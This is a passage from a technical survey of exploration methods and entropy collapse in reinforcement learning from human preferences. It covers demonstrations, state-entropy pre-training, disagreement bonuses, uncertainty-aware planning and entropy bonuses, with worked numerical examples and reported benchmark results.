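| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

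In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 3,000 points, less than a tenth of the expert's score. But the agent trained on the true score got only 4,640, so most of the shortfall comes from the learning algorithm rather than the learned reward. Demonstrations also helped in Q\*bert, where the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

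Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was still enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, however, training on ordinary comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation. Only the automatic labels prevented this, plausibly because they are the only labels that reliably cover the places the expert visits.

Demonstrations hurt when the demonstrator is not very good. In Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points and the agent could reach 1,600 without help, so the imitation term pulled the agent toward weaker play. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that term during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, the best scores come from tunnelling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball behind it. The expert never did this, and adding the automatic labels lowered the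 agent's score, presumably because the expert's play is always labelled as better.

The method can also fail because of small differences that are easy to miss. The software blanked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't read the reward from it. At one point it did this slightly differently in the recordings and in the live game, and the agent's scores dropped to zero in the games that depend on demonstrations. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent less sensitive to such differences made its performance worse.

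Many tasks also have no demonstrator. A person can easily recognise a good gallop, but hardly anyone could produce one by controlling the half-cheetah's six joints.

### Can the labeller steer the agent?

A person who can't demonstrate a task might still guide the agent towards it by preferring clips that show some progress. Christiano and colleagues saw this work in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. Random driving rarely overtakes anyone, so their agent had trouble learning from the game score, and about as much trouble learning from synthetic labels. The human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the game score.

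A year later, the same kind of help backfired. Ibarz and colleagues' human labellers had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they gave hints by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These hints produced what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

Suppose a labeller likes to see the agent walk right, toward a door, and the reward model learns to give 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left. The agent can then earn an average of 0.5 per step indefinitely by pacing back and forth, without ever opening the door. If the reward model gave -1 for each step left, pacing would earn nothing and the reward would be harmless potential shaping, but labellers who reward "exploring" have no reason to supply that penalty.

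The reward model also has no memory beyond its input, which in these experiments was four stacked frames, so it could not distinguish the agent's first visit to a corridor from its hundredth. A person who prefers exploration wants the reward for visiting a place to fade once the agent has been there, but a reward that depends only on the current frames can't fade with repeated visits.

The problem probably didn't arise in Enduro because the labellers' hint matches the goal. Driving up to the next car is useful every time the agent does it. In other games, the agent followed the labellers' hints instead of the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised dying, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and getting an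 easy hit after the restart.

The Enduro success is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it comes from a single run with human labels and a different learning algorithm solved the same problem without hints. Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 0 for the 2017 actor-critic agent trained on apparently synthetic comparisons, and 1,600 for their DQN. Another exploration method is therefore worth trying before relying on hints from labellers.

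### Exploring before the first label

In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues do without both demonstrations and hints. Before anyone labels a clip, the agent trains on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The objective is the *state entropy*, which measures how widely the agent's visits spread over the possible states:

$$\mathcal H(s)=-\mathbb E_{s\sim p(s)}[\log p(s)]$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$. State entropy is easy to confuse with policy entropy. The twitching half-cheetah has high policy entropy but low state entropy, because its random actions leave it lying in roughly the same place. A robot that runs, falls, rolls over and gets up has high state entropy, even if it chooses each torque almost deterministically.

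Nobody can compute $p(s)$ for a robot with a continuous state, so PEBBLE uses a nearest-neighbour estimate. The reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of its distance to the $k$-th nearest state in the agent's stored experience:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

If the state is only the robot's position, the robot has visited 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, and $k=1$, then moving to 0.3 metres earns $\log 0.1$, or −2.30, and moving to 1.2 metres earns $\log 1$, or 0. The software then divides these values by a running estimate of their standard deviation. Unlike the labellers' hints, this reward fades as the agent spends more time around 1.2 metres, because the nearest stored state gets closer. The agent then moves on.

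The estimate depends on the units of the state. In the half-cheetah's 17-number state, the joint velocities vary over a much wider range than the angles, so the robot can earn a lot of this reward by thrashing its legs.

Lee and colleagues pre-train for only 10,000 steps, about ten half-cheetah episodes, and use no labels. PEBBLE keeps this experience and, once labels arrive, replaces the novelty rewards with the reward model's predictions. A brief gallop during pre-training can therefore still improve the policy much later, when the labels have shown that galloping is good. The algorithms in the 2017 system learn only from recent behaviour and would have discarded the gallop.

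Lee and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with 1,400 queries and ten runs per version. Recomputing the stored rewards improved results considerably, and adding pre-training sped up learning and improved final performance. They show these results only as learning curves, without figures for the size of either gain. Pre-training also helped the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker when they added it to a re-implementation of the 2017 method, but they report no gain for the cheetah.

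With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on all three robots. The re-implemented 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 queries. Lee and colleagues also taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 labels, where Christiano and colleagues had needed 900. That reduction can't be attributed to pre-training alone, because the learning algorithm and the way of choosing queries had also changed.

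Pre-training soon became routine. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues used it with every method, including the agents that received the true reward. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't measure what pre-training contributes. The benchmark leaves out tasks with sparse rewards, partly because they raise exploration problems of their own. Success on it is therefore weak evidence of success in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent would be unlikely to score its first points within ten episodes of novelty-seeking.

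Pre-training also happens only once. If the half-cheetah settles on scooting after the labels start to arrive, this stage is already over.

### A bonus for disagreement between reward models

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring while it learns from labels. Their method, RUNE, uses the ensemble of reward models that systems like PEBBLE already have. The agent trains on the sum of the ensemble's average prediction and a bonus for disagreement:

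$$r^{\text{total}}_t=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

An exploration bonus steers the agent toward states where the reward models' predictions have a large standard deviation $\hat r_{\text{std}}$. This produces clips that a person can compare, and the resulting labels should bring the models' predictions closer together. The weight $\beta_t$ on this bonus starts at 0.05 and decays, so later in training the agent concentrates on the predicted reward.

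Suppose that three reward models predict 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for a galloping step and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for a scooting step. The averages are 0.50 and 0.51, so without a bonus the agent gets more reward for scooting. The standard deviations are 0.294 and 0.008. If the bonus is the standard deviation times $\beta=0.05$, the reward is $0.50+0.05\times0.294=0.515$ for galloping and about 0.510 for scooting, so the agent gets more reward for galloping.

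Liang and colleagues tried decay rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. At the middle rate, $\beta$ has dropped to 0.018 after 10,000 training steps. The gallop is then worth 0.505 and the scoot is still worth 0.510, so the agent prefers the scoot again. If the labeller hasn't seen a clip of a gallop by then, RUNE no longer helps.

The bonus is small. The networks' predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions is at most 0.94 and the bonus at most 0.047. RUNE can therefore change the agent's choice only between behaviours with nearly equal predicted rewards. It also depends on the networks disagreeing, and similar networks trained on the same labels can easily make the same mistake. If they predict 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for the gallop, the total is 0.136 and the agent keeps scooting, even if the true reward of a gallop is 0.9.

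Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and closing windows. They compared PEBBLE's success rates at the end of training with and without RUNE on six tasks, each with two label budgets. Averaged over these twelve settings, RUNE raised success from 86% to 96%. The largest gains were 20 percentage points, for closing a door with 500 labels and for sweeping an object into a hole with 10,000. The success rate in each setting is the average of five runs, and in several settings the runs differ by more than the gain. RUNE also raised the re-implemented 2017 method's success rate at pressing a button with 20,000 labels from 46% to 64%.

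Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that don't use the labels. One was the state-entropy reward from PEBBLE's pre-training, continued throughout the run. For the other two, the agent learns to predict the next state. One gives a bonus where a single predictor is wrong, and the other where five predictors disagree. They tuned all of these bonuses over the same range of weights. Each one made PEBBLE learn faster, and RUNE made it learn fastest on every task they tried, though they again show this only as curves.

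### Exploring where it matters for the task

RUNE did less well in later experiments. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) re-ran it on six Meta-World tasks with between 250 and 1,000 labels, five runs each. RUNE's average success rate was 60%, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. It did better than PEBBLE on three tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. On turning a door lock, RUNE scored 54% and PEBBLE 82%.

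They also plotted where the arm went during the door-lock task. After 200,000 steps, the RUNE agent was not concentrating its movements around the lock. It was visiting places where the reward models disagreed, which can include the large amount of empty space that the arm can reach but no one has labelled.

SENIOR's bonus depends on the ratio of a gripper position's density in the clips the labeller preferred to its density in the agent's recent experience. If a position makes up 4% of the preferred clips and 1% of the agent's recent experience, the ratio is 4. If it later makes up 8% of the agent's recent experience, the ratio falls to 0.5. SENIOR rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the predicted reward with a weight that decays, as in RUNE. With this bonus, the arm was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps.

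Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. The rate reached 97% when Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to Meta-Reward-Net, a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the labels. But SENIOR combines an exploration bonus with a new rule for choosing clips, so the gain can't be attributed to the bonus alone. In their ablation on Meta-Reward-Net, each part helped separately and using both worked best.

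In the SENIOR paper's real-robot tests, each method's best policy from all seeds was transferred to a robot arm and given 20 attempts at each of four tasks with doors and boxes. SENIOR succeeded in 84% of attempts on average, and the next-best method, a version of RUNE, in 58%. Choosing the best seed makes all these success rates higher than a typical run would give.

This bonus can only draw the agent toward states that already appear in preferred clips. If every clip shows the half-cheetah scooting, the preferred clips will be those that show fast scooting, and the bonus will encourage more of it. SENIOR makes the search around promising behaviour more efficient, but another method has to find that behaviour first.

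*OPRIDE* (2026) argues more generally against reducing uncertainty about the reward everywhere. It chooses queries from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and it argues that a label matters only if it could change which policy looks best. The reward need not be accurate in regions where the agent will do badly anyway. The paper adds that maximising information about the reward does not by itself guarantee a good policy. This is a good reason not to use labels on an arm that waves in empty space. The argument is harder to apply to the half-cheetah, because running looks like a low-return region as long as the reward model is wrong about it.

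One way around this problem is to train on one candidate reward at a time. The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a reward at random from those still consistent with the labels, trains a policy on it, and uses the resulting comparisons to update the set. In the galloping example, an agent trained on the third reward model alone gets 0.9 for a gallop and 0.52 for a scoot, so it gallops without a bonus. RUNE averages the predictions of all three models and needs a small bonus to make up a difference of 0.01. Drawing one reward at a time resembles the posterior sampling of Novoseller and colleagues. Every draw requires a newly optimised policy, which the paper assumes a separate reinforcement learning procedure can provide.

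The optimistic algorithm of Chen and colleagues is even less practical. In each round, it runs a mixed policy that switches from the optimistic policy to a fixed reference policy, once for every possible switching step. Each switching step needs one comparison of two complete runs, so a single round on 1,000-step half-cheetah episodes would take 1,000 labels.

### Planning with several kinds of uncertainty

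All the bonuses so far reward the agent after it has arrived somewhere. In UBP2, Nabail and colleagues have the agent look for informative behaviour before it moves. It learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to imagine what would follow from different sequences of actions. It scores each imagined sequence by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

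Here $\mu^r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\mu^q_H$ is the predicted value of what happens after the plan ends. The $\sigma$ terms measure the ensembles' uncertainty in the reward ($r$), the dynamics ($d$) and the long-run value ($q$), and the method adjusts the weights $\lambda$ during training. The horizon $H$ is 7 or 11 steps, depending on the task. For every move, the planner samples 512 sequences, shifts its search toward the 64 best, and repeats this six times. The agent performs only the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again.

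The dynamics term can help in the case where RUNE fails. If all the reward models wrongly predict the same low reward when the half-cheetah stands up, a bonus based on their disagreement is close to zero. But if the robot has never stood up, the dynamics models will probably disagree about how it would land, so UBP2 rewards the attempt and the person gets to see the robot upright.

The planner runs only until the last label arrives. A policy trained in the background then replaces it and acts without an uncertainty bonus.

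Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with a synthetic labeller, using 10 to 15 seeds per task. Label budgets ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Their main measure is the success rate averaged over a million-step run, so fast learning raises the score as well as good final performance. For each task they report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of results before averaging.

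UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net. A stripped-down version of UBP2, which plans with the same kind of learned models but ignores uncertainty, reached 62.6%. On average, planning alone therefore added very little, and most of the improvement came from using uncertainty. The gap was widest on some of the harder tasks, such as opening a drawer, where UBP2 averaged 77.7%, the stripped-down version 43.7% and RUNE 35.9%. However, RUNE came within a point of UBP2 on the sweeping task and did better than UBP2 at pressing the button of a coffee machine.

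Nabail and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, using five seeds per variant. "Optimistic choice of clips" in the table means UBP2's own rule for selecting queries.

| Version | Average over ten tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| Without uncertainty about long-run value | 74.3% |
| Without uncertainty about the dynamics | 69.8% |
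| Without the optimistic choice of clips | 69.3% |
| Without any of the four | 62.6% |

Uncertainty about the reward, which RUNE relies on, mattered least. Removing it lowered the average by 0.6 points, well within what a change of seeds could produce, and the version without it did better at opening a door (84.5% compared with 70.7%). Uncertainty about the dynamics mattered much more. These results suggest that an agent finds more behaviour worth labelling by testing what its body can do than by looking for places where its reward models disagree. They don't prove that the reward term is useless, because the value estimates depend on the predicted rewards and may carry some of the same information.

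Nabail and colleagues chose the planning horizon separately for each task, and the choice strongly affected performance. Planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 improved performance on three tasks but reduced it on all five tasks in another test. On the sweeping task, average success fell from 36.4% to 15.0%. This may be because errors in a learned dynamics model accumulate over a longer plan. With camera images as input, UBP2 did well on a walking robot but did worse than a method without a dynamics model on a running cheetah.

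After training, they also tried to make the agent cautious by penalising uncertain plans instead of rewarding them. Success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%, so a signal that helps an agent find new behaviour does not necessarily measure danger.

A proof shows that UBP2's average regret shrinks as it gathers experience, but only under strong assumptions. The planner must find the best plan every time, and the models' uncertainty estimates must bound their true errors with high probability. The proof also assumes Gaussian process models, while the experiments use ensembles of neural networks. For a learned reward, the error bound is the hardest of these assumptions to meet, because the models in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way.

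### Choosing a method

The right choice depends on why the clips look alike, and watching twenty random pairs before paying for labels is usually enough to find out. The share of ties is also easy to check, and a high share often means that the agent isn't reaching anything the labeller cares about.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Someone who can perform the task, and recordings that match what the agent observes | Imitation holds the agent back if the demonstrator is mediocre |
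| Hints from the labeller | A hint that stays useful however often the agent follows it | The agent repeats the hinted movement and ignores the goal |
| State-entropy pre-training | Free interaction before the first label, and a sensible distance between states | The agent seeks irrelevant novelty, and the exploration ends before the policy narrows |
| Disagreement bonus (RUNE) | An ensemble of reward models | The bonus disappears where the models share an error, and can lead the agent away from the task |
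| Preferred but rarely visited states (SENIOR) | Labelled clips that already go in the right direction | The agent stays close to the best behaviour it has shown so far |
| Planning with uncertainty (UBP2) | A learned dynamics model, several ensembles, and a search at every step | Errors in the dynamics model spoil longer plans, and results from images are mixed |

If the robot only twitches, state-entropy pre-training is the obvious first method to try, since it requires only a few thousand simulation steps and no labels. It is less attractive on a physical robot, where seeking unfamiliar states can cause accidents such as falls down stairs.

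If nearly every query is a tie even after pre-training, the agent probably needs a demonstration. One good episode may be enough. The imitation term should be phased out once the agent overtakes the demonstrator, so it helps to check for this early. If nobody can demonstrate the task, a simple substitute is to start the robot in different positions. A half-cheetah that starts some episodes upright and others on its back will produce clips of both, whatever the reward model currently predicts.

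If the clips were varied at first and then became alike, the agent needs a reason to keep exploring. RUNE is easy to add to a system that already has an ensemble, but its average advantage over PEBBLE shrank to seven points when another group tested it, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard. UBP2 has better results on robot arms and makes sense when environment steps are hard to collect but extra computation is readily available. For a fast simulator, a curiosity bonus based on disagreement between dynamics models takes less computation and uses the kind of uncertainty that mattered most in UBP2's ablation, though none of these studies compares the two directly.

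## Keeping the policy random enough while the reward is being learned

An agent that finds a new behaviour has to keep producing it until someone has compared it with another. Early in training, the reward model has few labels, so its predictions for most behaviour are little better than guesses, but the policy starts to follow them immediately.

### How an early mistake becomes permanent

Entropy collapse can spoil a learned reward by removing the behavior needed to correct it. Suppose the half-cheetah gallops in some early clips and scoots on its back in others, and the first reward model happens to predict slightly more reward for scooting. Each policy update then lowers the policy's entropy and makes galloping rarer in the clips, so fewer queries can reveal the mistake. Once the clips no longer show any galloping, collecting more labels can't correct the error.

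To make it less likely that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy, Christiano and colleagues began their Atari experiments by collecting 500 comparisons from an untrained policy. They trained the reward model on these for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the agent began to learn. Similarly, the imitation library, a Python package that implements the method, by default collects about a tenth of the comparisons before the agent trains and fits the first reward model for 200 times the usual number of epochs. This early training reduces the errors a reward model makes because it is untrained, but it does less to correct errors about behavior that an untrained policy rarely produces, such as galloping.

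### Two behaviours and 700 queries

Suppose each clip shows galloping with probability $q$ and scooting otherwise. A random pair contains exactly one gallop with probability $2q(1-q)$, and only these mixed pairs show which behaviour the person prefers. The table assumes 700 queries, a constant $q$, and a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model, with a gallop worth 1 more in total reward than a scoot. The last column gives the chance that the person picks the gallop in at most half of the mixed pairs, including the case where there are no mixed pairs.

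| Share of clips that show galloping ($q$) | Entropy of the choice, in nats | Expected mixed pairs | Chance that the labels don't favour galloping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 350 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 14 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.4 | 49% |

At $q=0.001$, the person never compares a gallop with a scoot in about a quarter of runs. In nearly another quarter, the few labels comparing the two are split evenly or favour scooting, because the person picks the worse clip 27% of the time at this reward gap. Two runs with identical settings can therefore learn opposite preferences by chance.

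A logarithmic axis is better for watching entropy near zero. An entropy of 0.056 nats leaves ten times as many useful comparisons as an entropy of 0.008 nats, but the two values look almost the same on a linear axis when the curve starts at 0.693.

In a real run, $q$ changes as the labels come in. If half of the clips show galloping during the first 175 queries and none do afterwards, the person still compares the two behaviours about 88 times. The policy can then narrow without much harm to this part of the reward, but narrowing before the person has made these comparisons causes problems.

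### Why a corrected reward doesn't quickly restore the behaviour

Even if a few lucky labels correct the reward model, the policy may take a long time to change. Many policies that choose among separate actions are *softmax* policies, which give each action a score and pick it with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. For these policies, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the gradient with respect to an action's score is proportional to the action's probability times its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

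If galloping and scooting are the only two actions and galloping is better by $\Delta$, its advantage is $(1-q)\Delta$. The gradient for its score is therefore proportional to

$$q(1-q)\,\Delta$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when both behaviours are equally common and 0.001 when galloping has a probability of 0.1%. Suppose exact gradient steps take 100 updates to raise the probability of galloping from 10% to 50%. With the same step size, reaching 50% would take about 800 updates from 1% and about 7,600 from 0.1%.

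Real algorithms estimate the gradient from samples. At $q=0.001$, a batch of 64 choices contains no gallop 94% of the time. If every choice in the batch is a scoot with the same reward, none is better than the average and the policy doesn't change. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes the same problem in policies that put nearly all their probability on one action, which get neither a useful gradient nor the noise that might move them away from that action by chance.

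A third action can make the delay worse. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies on the same three-action problem, with exact gradients and fixed rewards. Both policies start with a 94% probability of choosing the worst action. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first drifts toward a suboptimal action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

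Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the cause self-trapping. Suppose the half-cheetah sometimes falls, and falling is worse than scooting. Each fall makes falling less likely, and most of the freed probability goes to scooting because it is already the most common behaviour. To counter this, they weight each update by the action's advantage times its *surprisal*, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so that an unlikely success counts for more. In problems with a single state, they prove that a limiting version of this rule escapes in time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The rule also helped a small neural network recover from bad starting points on an image task. These results assume that the reward is correct, so the method would speed up recovery only after someone has labelled a gallop.

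The choice of algorithm also matters. Trust region policy optimization, which was used to train the 2017 robots, is closely related to the natural policy gradient, which changes an action's score in proportion to its advantage, without the factor $q$. Raising the action's probability from 0.1% to 50% then takes only about 1.5 times as many steps as raising it from 1% to 50%. But the algorithm still has to sample a gallop to estimate its advantage.

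Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show how such updates change the entropy. For an ordinary policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the change in one step is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)A(s,a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the actions the policy already favours have the higher advantage, and tends to rise when a rare action has the higher advantage. The advantage is computed from the reward the agent trains on, so entropy falls in the same way whether the reward model is right or wrong about scooting. If the policy recovers, entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.693 as the probability of galloping rises from 1% to 50%, then falls again as galloping takes over.

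### Paying the agent to stay random

The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\beta\mathcal H$ to the reward the agent tries to maximise, where $\mathcal H$ is the policy's entropy and $\beta$ is the bonus's weight. Christiano and colleagues adjusted only this setting of trust region policy optimization. The algorithm normally relies on limiting the size of each policy update to keep the agent exploring, and they explain that this can fail when the reward keeps changing. They set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the swimmer and 0.01 for every other robot task. Their Atari agents also used 0.01, the standard setting for the algorithm they used there.

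These bonuses are weak protection against a confident mistake. If the reward model predicts $\Delta$ more for scooting and the agent makes a single choice between the two behaviours, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus gallops with probability

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=0.01$, a predicted gap of 0.01 leaves the probability of galloping at 27%. A gap of 0.05 reduces it to 0.7%, and a gap of 0.1 to 0.005%. The 2017 system scales the robots' predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so even a gap of 0.1 is small. To keep galloping at 1% against a gap of 1, the bonus would have to be about 0.22. On Atari, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the same bonus of 0.01 is twenty times larger relative to the reward.

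Once the reward model is right, the bonus keeps the policy from always choosing the good behaviour. In the example, a bonus of 0.22 makes the robot scoot 1% of the time forever. Random torques at every step can hurt performance far more than that on a robot that has to balance. It makes sense to reduce the bonus over time, but only after the person has compared the main alternatives.

A larger problem is that the agent can earn the bonus without changing its overall behavior. Doubling the standard deviation of all six of the half-cheetah's torques increases entropy by about 4.2 nats, which adds 0.042 to the reward per step at $\beta=0.01$. The robot may just scoot more shakily, and the clips can still look alike. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) similarly criticizes entropy bonuses for often varying individual actions or words without producing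 different overall strategies.

One approach is to score several trajectories together. The score of a set is its average reward multiplied by a measure of its diversity, and every trajectory in the set receives the same learning signal. Suppose a scoot has a predicted reward of 0.8 and a gallop 0.3. Four scoots with a diversity of 0.1 score 0.08. Three scoots and a gallop with a diversity of 0.5 score 0.34, so training makes the gallop more likely even though its predicted reward is too low. On small grid-world tasks, this approach solved more configurations than standard methods. It requires a simulator that can restart from chosen states and a sensible measure of diversity. The experiments use known rewards, so it would be interesting to try the approach with a learned one.

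Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their system, but removing the bonus wasn't one of them, so we don't know how much it contributed to the 2017 results.

### Adjusting the bonus automatically

In soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses, the weight on entropy is called the *temperature*, $\alpha$. As *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) explains, the ratio of the temperature to the scale of the reward determines how much the agent explores. That is awkward with a learned reward, whose scale can shift at every refit. The algorithm can instead aim for a target entropy $\overline{\mathcal H}$ by minimising

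$$L(\alpha)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\alpha\overline{\mathcal H}\big]=\alpha\,(\mathcal H-\overline{\mathcal H})$$

The temperature rises while the entropy is below the target and falls while it is above.

The experimenter still has to choose the target entropy. A common default is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for the half-cheetah. If the torques follow independent normal distributions, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 for each torque, on a scale from −1 to 1. That much noise would vary a scooting gait slightly but probably wouldn't turn it into a gallop.

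Experiments on language models show how hard it is to choose a fixed entropy bonus. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming problems, using a program to mark each answer right or wrong. They tried five coefficients from the same starting checkpoint. Entropy still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.0001, but with 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 it eventually shot up and the model broke down. In another experiment, with the coefficient set to 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another.

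He and colleagues started the entropy bonus's coefficient at zero and raised it by 0.005 whenever entropy was below a target of 0.2. Whenever entropy was above the target, they lowered the coefficient by 0.005 and switched the bonus off. This kept entropy from collapsing and improved test scores, although entropy remained unstable when the algorithm took four gradient steps on each batch. They suspect that the bonus then raises the probability of many unsuitable words, because it covers the whole vocabulary.

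Language models also have a *sampling temperature*, which divides every score before the model chooses a word and is separate from the $\alpha$ of soft actor-critic. In the two-behaviour example, a sampling temperature of 2 would raise the probability of galloping from 0.1% to 3.1% and the expected number of mixed pairs in 700 queries from 1.4 to about 42. On a robot with continuous torques, the same change would mostly make each movement noisier.

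He et al. found that at a sampling temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 training steps, after which learning stagnated. A temperature of 1.0 worked better. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found 0.6 too low, but reports that too high a temperature produces poor initial rewards and slows learning. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping entropy around 0.3, measured at the sampling temperature. That figure is for language models and gives no guidance for policies that output torques. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that temperature alone can't stabilise exploration. At high temperatures, training on correct answers raises entropy, while training on incorrect ones speeds up its collapse.

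### Adding partly random trajectories

A person can also get varied clips without making the trained policy more random. In the imitation library, the `exploration_frac` setting controls the share of trajectories generated with partly random actions. The documentation recommends it for a policy that explores too little and "gets stuck with a wrong reward". The default is zero, so users have to turn it on.

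At each step of such a trajectory, there is a 0.5 probability that the software chooses again between the trained policy and a random one. When it does, it picks either with equal probability. Control therefore switches between them every four steps on average, or every 0.2 seconds on the half-cheetah, so a 1.5-second clip will show a scoot with frequent interruptions. Lowering the probability of choosing again to 0.02 gives stretches of about 100 steps, or five seconds. The robot then has more time to reach a different position, and the trained policy can act from there.

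With `exploration_frac` at 0.1, about 126 of 700 random pairs contain one exploratory clip and one ordinary clip. Those comparisons can stop the reward model from scoring unfamiliar movements as worthless, but they use some of the person's labels on clips of random movement. Random actions are also unlikely to produce a gallop, just as they were at the start of training. They work better for behaviour that a short disturbance can reveal, such as a robot recovering from a push.

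Better labels also don't change the policy directly. If a partly random trajectory shows that galloping is good but the policy still gallops only 0.1% of the time, it will still recover slowly. The extra trajectories therefore work best while the policy still has some entropy, or alongside a bonus that lets it respond to the new labels.

### What the language-model evidence shows

Most recent research on entropy collapse is on language models trained to solve mathematics and programming problems. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without trying to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

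They fitted performance $R$ as a function of entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of $b-a$. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the final score with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

The close fit doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau, because entropy falls and performance rises in every run, and a simple curve can often relate two quantities that both change smoothly over time. Cui and colleagues say that the relationship may not be universal, since other models and training methods show different patterns.

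Changing the entropy directly is a better test. Cui and colleagues found that a tiny share of words accounts for much of the covariance that lowers entropy. One of their methods, *KL-Cov*, penalised large changes in the probabilities of just those words, between 0.02% and 0.2% of the total. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. An ordinary entropy bonus of 0.005 also kept entropy stable but gave no better results than the alternatives. A penalty for moving away from the starting model stabilised entropy too, but made performance worse. It therefore matters which choices stay open, and a high average entropy can come from unhelpful ones.

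He et al. studied what causes entropy to collapse. Taking two or four gradient steps on each batch, instead of one, made entropy fall much faster and led to worse test scores. Collecting four times as many responses per batch, while still taking four steps, didn't prevent the collapse, and using smaller batches with one step each didn't cause it. The likely cause is therefore reusing data from a slightly older policy. If a policy narrows too early with a similar algorithm, the number of gradient steps per batch is worth checking before adding an entropy bonus.

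The strongest counterevidence comes from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They used the same kind of adaptive bonus to hold a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without giving up entropy, contrary to what the formula might suggest.

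Entropy was also a poor guide to average accuracy across their benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.89 in programming to 0.63 in instruction following, and it was close to zero on most of the mathematics benchmarks. Entropy was more closely related to the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, with correlations that were positive on all five mathematics benchmarks and reached 0.59. This second measure is closer to what preference learning requires, because a person can label a good behaviour only if it sometimes appears.

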